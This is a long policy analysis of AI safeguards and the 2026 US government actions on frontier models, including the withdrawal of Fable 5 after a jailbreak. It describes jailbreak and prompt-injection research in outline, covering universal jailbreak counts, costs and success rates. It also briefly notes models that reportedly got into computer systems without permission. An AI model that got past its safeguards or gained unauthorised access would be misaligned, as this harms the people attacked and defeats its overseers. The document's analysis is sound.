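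A published threshold also needs an expiry or review date. Three years after the 1992 agreement, a researcher could break a 40-bit key with borrowed computers, but general permission for strong encryption didn't come until 2000. AI is advancing faster than that, so a threshold that singled out the most dangerous model of 2025 would soon cover ordinary products. Officials would then have to spend time licensing those products while looking for the next dangerous model.

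The failures of the encryption and satellite rules are weaker evidence against strict AI controls than they seem. With encryption, the government mainly feared losing intelligence, which is serious but not as serious as an engineered epidemic. Strong encryption also mostly protects the people who use it, whereas an AI model that can find software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. If a model could help a novice kill a million people, preventing that would be worth losing 13 or even 45 points of market share.

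That argument works only if the control stops the dangerous use, and in three of the four cases the buyers found another supplier. India turned to the Soviet Union, software customers could choose foreign encryption products, and satellite operators could buy from European suppliers. Open-weight models trail closed ones so closely in cyber skills that holding back one company's closed model may delay the danger by only a few months. That could be enough time to repair the software flaws the model has found, but it is much too short to prepare for a new kind of biological attack.

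## Which safeguards reduce the danger and leave most civilian use alone?

The encryption and satellite rules restricted whole products because a few buyers might misuse them. With AI, a developer can often restrict something narrower, such as one kind of request or user, and other safeguards don't involve the model.

Judging a safeguard requires measuring how much danger it removes and how much legitimate use it stops. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark does this by pairing each of about 1,000 harmful requests, on subjects such as weapons and terrorism, with a similar harmless one. A model gets one score for helping with the harmful requests and another for refusing the harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would get the best possible score on the first and the worst on the second. For most real safeguards, nobody has published both measurements.

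### Which models should the rules cover?

A government first has to decide which models need safeguards. It can go by the computing power used in training, the size of the developer, or what a model can do in tests.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 100 trillion trillion. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that training compute is a poor proxy for the ability to do harm. The Ukrainian military uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. Researchers have also shown that drug-discovery software can generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds. A compute threshold misses systems like these and catches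 large models that nobody has a credible way to misuse.

Gupta and Reddie think compute rules are politically fragile because the rules never state which harm they should prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy, without having to show that the danger had gone away.

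The battlefield examples show that small systems can be deadly, but they are less informative about the danger of a novice learning virology or hacking from a general-purpose model. Compute has been a more useful guide to that danger, although any fixed threshold goes out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given skill to a third each year, then after four years a model would need only about 1.2% of the original compute to reach that skill, which would put it far below the old threshold.

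The alternative is to test models for the dangerous skill. Gupta and Reddie want tests of whether a model can design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, rather than whether it can describe a nerve agent. If a test showed that someone could do this with cheaper hardware, the government would update its thresholds. Companies already use tested capability in their own safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these policies set thresholds at which a company adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm.

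Supporters of compute as a measure reply that it is easy to measure in advance. A developer knows roughly how many chips it will run and for how long, and an auditor can check the figure against a data centre's records. A capability test can't be run until the model exists, and by then a thief could have copied it. Gupta and Reddie accept that compute has some use and that a central testing body could become a bottleneck.

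The government could use compute only to choose which models to test, and use the test results to choose which ones to restrict. The developer of a harmless large model would lose some time to testing, but the model's users would keep their access. Officials would still need a way to require testing of a small model that looked dangerous.

Developer size is the easiest measure to check, and using it spares start-ups. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold makes sense for paperwork, which a large company can afford more easily, but it makes less sense for safeguards against weapons, because a company with 20 employees can publish a dangerous model.

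### Filtering dangerous topics

A topic filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI model that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says its filters for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that most flagged requests in the company's own apps go to a weaker model, and the user sees a notice. When a filter flags a harmless request by mistake, the user therefore usually still gets an answer from a good, though weaker, model.

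Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated break-ins, code that exploits a flaw | Block until the company can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
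| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The second group is the difficult one, because a request for help breaking into a system looks the same whether or not the owner has agreed. Companies pay security professionals to break into their systems and report how they did it.

Because the filters make mistakes, Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". A disguised dangerous request then has to look very innocent to get through, but a wider margin also blocks more harmless requests.

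Biologists bore most of the burden of Fable 5's safeguards, which blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or homework benefited most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

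*Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version's filters on security work are triggered about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The drop is partly due to better accuracy and partly to Anthropic's decision to let the public use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. Requests for simulated break-ins still go to a weaker model.

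Neither figure is a false-refusal rate. An 85% fall could leave one harmless biology question in a hundred blocked, or one in seven, depending on the starting rate. User complaints provide a little more evidence. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes how the filter affected Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation. It sent nearly every session on his account to a weaker model, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". His case is an anecdote, but a worrying one, since disease modellers are among the people a government would want to have the best tools in an epidemic. OpenAI also acknowledges, in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

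Even if safeguards affect only a tiny share of civilian requests, the loss could be large, because some of those requests are worth far more than many routine ones, such as polishing emails. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic had it design proteins that bind to targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly 50% of its designs worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. In the public version, molecular design requests go to a weaker model.

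The filters appear to be much harder to bypass on some models than on others. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models to find universal jailbreaks, which it defines as inputs that unlock more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok, while more than $14,000 of searching found none on the two most resistant models. The attacks combined techniques that were already public, so someone with a new technique might do better. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, although the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models.

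If one company's model refuses an attacker, the attacker can try another company's, so a strict filter removes the most danger when it covers something only the first company's model can do. Anthropic applies this idea to software flaws, where it tries to block only the discoveries that other widely available models couldn't make. This applies the marginal-risk test to a single request instead of a whole model, which leaves far more users unaffected.

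### Letting some people in first

A filter works only from the text. Under trusted access, a developer checks who the users are and gives approved users capabilities that it withholds from everyone else. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users and widens access as safeguards improve.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous to release publicly, so that they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company added about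 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

The purpose is to give defenders a head start. They have to find a flaw, confirm that it's real, tell the people who maintain the software, write a fix and get users to install it. An attacker who later finds the same flaw can't use it on computers that have the fix. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had roughly that long.

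Finding the flaws was faster than repairing them. By late May, maintainers of open-source software (code that anyone may use and change, and that volunteers often look after) had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early, since the industry customarily allows 90 days before publishing a flaw.

By November that explanation no longer fit the data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found that only 217 of the 5,276 confirmed flaws in Anthropic's public register, or about 4%, were marked as fixed. Since his September count, the register had gained 4,613 entries and only 15 fixes. At that pace the backlog would take decades to clear, so either repairs had almost stopped or the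 register was missing many of them. It probably was missing some, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Anthropic reports that business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid staff and didn't need to persuade someone outside the company to read a report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had analysed 34 and found that 19 weren't security flaws. Some other maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

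So the head start reduces the danger a good deal for Mozilla but much less for a volunteer with a day job. It can even make things worse for the volunteer, who has to read false reports as well as real ones.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, reaches more organisations. Its two levels are Daybreak Blue, for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for sensitive work such as simulated attacks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with small budgets, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

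A small firm, such as a dentist's office, can also get some of the protection without joining, by paying a security company that uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike can use the models on their customers' behalf without giving them direct access. Depending on the job, OpenAI's safeguards can include identity checks, logs of what the model does and limits on which systems it may test.

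Most organisations that need such tools are not yet members of Glasswing or Daybreak. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members were 0.1% of the total and Daybreak's 2,000 were 1%.

Foreign researchers have a harder time getting access than American ones. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, while the company worked with the US government on wider access. OpenAI's $1 billion starts with the United States, and the company limits its special access for life scientists to select institutions with service agreements. A biologist at a small university abroad could be trustworthy and still have no way to prove it to either company.

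Giving more organisations access to a model raises the risk that someone will misuse it. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an employee misuses the model or a criminal steals a password. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 18%. With 2,000 it is about 86%, and with 200,000 it is a near certainty. A developer can make each failure less harmful by logging what people do, limiting how much one account can do and cutting off anyone who breaks the rules. It could also give a water company a tool that scans only the company's own software.

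Trusted access works differently in biology, where a few months is too short to prepare a defence. A head start for vetted biologists might produce useful medicines, but it wouldn't make the capability safe to release to everyone afterwards. The checks on users might have to stay in place for years, so excluding good researchers would do more lasting harm.

### Protection outside the model

Some safeguards leave the AI user alone and make a later step of an attack harder.

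Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence generally has to buy pieces of DNA. The companies that make the DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening doesn't affect a student who asks a chatbot about viruses. The suppliers pay for the software and staff, and some legitimate laboratories have to wait while the staff review their orders.

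Screening works only if suppliers do it well. In a 2024 test, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could also get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

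An attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, or split an order among several that do. A law requiring every supplier to screen would address the first problem, and suppliers could reduce the second by sharing information about suspicious orders. Even imperfect screening helps because it also applies to an attacker who used a stolen model, a foreign model or an old textbook. If a filter stopped nine in ten would-be attackers and screening independently stopped half of the others, 5% would get past both.

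Faster software repair also reduces the danger while leaving most civilian use alone, and much of it is inexpensive. Tom's Hardware's *Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on just one or two* reports that 11 of the 23 critical open-source projects in a recent survey had no more than two maintainers. Hiring two more engineers for each of those 11, at $200,000 apiece, would cost $4.4 million a year, less than half a percent of OpenAI's $1 billion commitment. New engineers would need time to learn old code, and the original maintainers may not want colleagues, but the hiring would help with the step where Glasswing got stuck. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits have started a similar effort, Patch the Planet, which ITPro reports had more than 30 participating projects, including cURL and Python.

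Users also have to install the repairs. A hospital can't restart its intensive care monitors every day, so frequent updates take up staff time and sometimes equipment. Subsidizing that work might improve the hospital's security more than a subscription to a better model would.

The remaining task is to prevent theft of the model's weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters or identity checks. Developers can give fewer employees access, encrypt the weights when they are not in use, and limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them.

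Limiting how fast data can leave a developer's servers would slow the theft of a model, and ordinary users would barely notice. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection limited to one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to copy it. The same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of answers every second. A real service has many connections, so the developer would have to limit the total as well. The limit would also slow research, because the developer's own engineers often need to move models.

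Competitors can also copy what a model can do without stealing its weights, through distillation. They train a new model on a stronger model's answers, sometimes using thousands of fake accounts to collect them. Anthropic has made this harder by stopping new accounts from editing certain parts of earlier conversations. The change will eventually affect a small number of legitimate customers too.

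None of this replaces safeguards on the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends several layers of defence and warns against using society's ability to recover to excuse preventable risks. That seems right for biology in particular, where recovery could mean waiting for a vaccine while people die.

### How serious is a broken filter?

Researchers will keep finding jailbreaks, and a government needs a way to tell which are dangerous and which are only embarrassing. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on it before then.

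Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- scope, or how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- ease of deployment, or how little skill and effort it takes to use;
- ease of discovery, or how easily an attacker could find it.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how much the other scores can change the rating. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to flood a website with traffic until it crashes. Criminals already sell that service, so the gain is zero unless the model does it better. A gain of three means the jailbroken model is about as capable in an attack as it would be with no safeguards.

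The severity of a jailbreak depends on what other tools can already do, so it changes as those tools improve. An earlier proposal by Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in software that ran on millions of servers. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

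The draft rates jailbreaks, and a government would still have to decide what to do about them. It could tie its response to the capability gain, for example like this (the middle two rows are guesses at what those scores might mean):

| Capability gain | What an attacker gets | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond existing tools | The developer fixes it in a normal update |
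| 1 | A modest saving of time | The developer fixes it by an agreed date |
| 2 | Help that no public tool provides | The developer blocks that task for the public, but vetted defenders keep it |
| 3 | Nearly the model's full attacking ability | The developer suspends public access if the jailbreak is also broad and easy to use |

A jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June. Amazon researchers had used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested weaker models, many could find the same flaws, and all could write the same demonstration. If those tests were right, the jailbreak added little or no capability, and a normal update would have been enough. Anthropic's eventual fix blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, even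 though an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

The difficulty is deciding who assigns the score. Anthropic had a strong interest in finding that the jailbreak was minor. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies dispute the severity of problems outsiders report and set their own timetables for fixing them. A shared scale would at least make those disputes more specific, but an independent tester would need to be able to run the comparison.

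A moving baseline also has the weakness described earlier for marginal risk, since many small gains can each score close to zero but add up to a large one. The rating is useful for deciding how to respond this week, but a government can't use it to judge whether the total danger from all models has become too high. It would also be hard to apply in biology, where nobody can easily check whether a jailbroken model's instructions would work.

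### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards don't work on open-weight models. Users can remove a filter that the developer ships with the model. Nobody checks the user's identity, keeps a log or cuts off an abuser. A jailbreak rating is of little use because the developer can't update the copies people already have. Davies found the safeguards of open-weight models about 15 times easier to defeat than those of closed ones.

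The benefits of open-weight models are also hard to get any other way. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. A university can adapt the model to a local language, and a company can keep using it after the original developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt. Open-weight models also help many of the people whom trusted access leaves out, such as the foreign biologist and the volunteer maintainer, who can download one without anybody's approval.

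Having the weights doesn't make a model safe for its owner. A hospital that runs its own model may gain privacy but lose some protection against intruders. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on tests in which attackers hid instructions in material that a model was processing. The attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's open models and 2.3% of the time against Google's best closed model.

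Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that can remain effective after people download the model. In 2025 researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed text related to biological threats before training small models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted considerable efforts to teach them the missing knowledge afterwards, but they could still use such information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The method suits biology better than hacking, because a model that learns to write software well also learns much of what it needs to attack software.

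A developer could also delay publishing a model's weights. It could first offer the model through its own service, with filters and logs, and publish the weights several months later if nothing alarming happened. Software makers could fix the flaws the model finds in the meantime. People who only need answers would lose little, but a hospital that can't send its records to an outside service would have to wait. The delay would achieve much less for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because there would be no comparable fix to install.

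The decision to release weights is hardest for the first open-weight model with a dangerous capability, because the developer is making a permanent choice for everyone. Blocking later models achieves much less, since they add less risk. The case for withholding the weights is strongest for that first model, especially in biology. A government could still let vetted hospitals and laboratories use it on secure computers, which would preserve some of the medical benefit, although the volunteer and the small university abroad would probably be left out again.

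## What happened when the US government intervened in frontier AI in 2026?

Several times in 2026, including when Fable 5 was withdrawn, American officials weighed a suspected danger against the needs of people who were using a model or waiting for one. They had no published rules for these decisions, and in June they had no rules at all.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, two months after Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos Preview could do. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

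The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for using it. A developer could ask whether its new model counted as a covered frontier model, a category based only on cyber capability. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government could choose together.

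Earlier drafts had allowed the government 90 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, calling the cut "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. He expected the order to cover only models that made a big jump in cyber capability, as Mythos had. In the invented example used earlier, where a new model is worth $60 billion a year more to its users than the last one, the cut would reduce the maximum cost of a review to those users from about $14.8 billion to $4.9 billion. The cost would be lower if officials tested the model while the company was preparing to launch it.

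Another clause provides that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from using the order to create a licensing scheme, but it doesn't affect powers that Congress had already given to agencies, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used ten days later.

### The directive of June 12

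By then the administration and Anthropic distrusted each other. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while the company insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. Anthropic, the first American company to receive that designation, challenged it in court.

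The government and Anthropic also disagreed over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the government approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out on June 9.

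On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

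By Anthropic's account, at 1 p.m. on June 12 the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone.

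Restricting access by nationality was poorly suited to the danger. The letter's terms would have let an American criminal who knew the jailbreak keep using Fable 5 while barring a Canadian hospital. Such a criminal lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Sacks gave the administration's account the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*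 (2026) reports that Sacks also accused the company of inconsistency, since it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Other officials described hours of calls in which Anthropic dismissed the report. One told Axios that anything as capable as Mythos should go through the administration first, so the government could strengthen its defences. A White House official said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that innovation was the top priority but "our hands were tied".

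Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. By its account, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic also said it had told the government about the launch in advance, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem.

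Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings.

Anthropic described what this jailbreak had produced, while the administration also worried about what the next one might produce. One jailbreak is some evidence that others exist, but a single narrow one is weak evidence against the record of testing before the launch. Testers from the American and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's later tests on weaker models also support its account. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, though the company reports that CAISI tested both the old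 and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The administration had a better case for asking for a pause than for the way it imposed one. On June 12 nobody outside Anthropic had checked the company's claims, and a suspension of a few days can be reversed, unlike the theft of data. Anthropic could have offered to suspend Fable 5 over a weekend while CAISI repeated Amazon's tests. Officials could have told the company exactly what worried them and given it more than 90 minutes to reply.

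The jailbreak also doesn't explain the withdrawal of Mythos 5, because its vetted users already had the version with looser safeguards. A possible reason, according to a source quoted by Semafor, was that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion was well founded, it would have been a stronger reason to act than anything in Amazon's report, but the government has published no evidence for it.

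Some people saw the directive as revenge for the Pentagon dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that view by celebrating the directive. Sacks denied any connection. The critics also faulted Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the government's reaction.

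### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis at the time. It probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. It has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Under a related rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

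Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this framework plausible on its face, but how well it fits depends on what the government says Anthropic was exporting:

- The model's weights are the clearest case, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the safeguards.
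- Some of the model's answers might count, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items such as hacking tools. If the filters block those answers, though, there is no export to control.
- Access to the running model is the hardest case to defend. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access.

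Because the directive covered all access by foreigners, the government had to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to rely on. The legal question therefore depended on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the power to send such letters covers activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Finding bugs in software isn't an obvious example. The article also says that the government has used private letters before, but none this broad.

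If remote use is an export, the Commerce Department can cut off foreign users of any American model, not just Anthropic's, with a private letter. Otherwise, the department has little power over a dangerous model that runs on American servers, whoever is using it.

### How the models came back

In a letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The government evidently still treated access by a foreigner as an export but no longer saw every foreigner as a risk.

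The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter to block Amazon's technique. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for government research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

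Access to the more dangerous model returned first, but only for vetted users, as trusted access is meant to work. This helped defenders abroad less. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days. At the end of June, Anthropic and the US government were still discussing when the company's international partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

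### OpenAI's delayed launch

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

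The limited version went to around 20 companies on June 26. OpenAI complied but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders, and shouldn't become the long-term default. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself.

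CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. When news reports described this as government approval, a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that release decisions were entirely up to the companies.

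The official was right about the text of the June order, but OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after another company had refused one and lost two models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls worked as an implicit threat to every other developer. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that one president could decide in secret which companies may release their models.

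The request to OpenAI also weakens the theory that the administration was only punishing Anthropic, since a company on good terms with the White House faced restrictions over a similar capability. OpenAI did get gentler treatment, with time to prepare and no threat of criminal penalties. This may be partly because its model wasn't yet public, so officials could ask for a delay without taking anything away from existing users.

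### A framework that outsiders can't read

The agencies finished the framework at the start of August. Companies that attended a White House meeting on August 4 agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration decided not to publish it. The June order allowed officials to classify the cyber test and its threshold, but did not require them to keep the framework itself secret. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

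There are good reasons to keep some of the testing framework secret. If all of it were public, companies could train their models on the test questions, and a hostile government could learn which attacks American officials consider possible. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* says that evaluators must hide details that would help an attacker, but that there is no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. That seems right, since a company can't decide whether to volunteer for a review if it doesn't know what the review involves. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports the same worry about firms that officials hadn't briefed.

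Outsiders have learned little since. In September the government released 132 pages of records after the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called the release "very partly" revealing. The White House's cyber office later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

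CAISI is also releasing less information. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Some officials saw this as an attempt by National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to gain more say over testing. CAISI did later publish results for Chinese models, so the public may now find it easier to learn what the government thinks of a Chinese model than of an American one.

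### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board to oversee them. Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

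The accord covers more dangers than the June order does. Its controls are meant to address biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and to stop models from getting into computer systems without permission, as several had done that summer. But the accord isn't legally binding on the companies, and its text includes only a suggestion that it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time".

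Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. He announced it on October 4 and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical safety controls by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies must choose auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor could help write better standards, but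 may find it hard to insist on strict ones if it depends on the company for its fee.

### The cryptography discoveries

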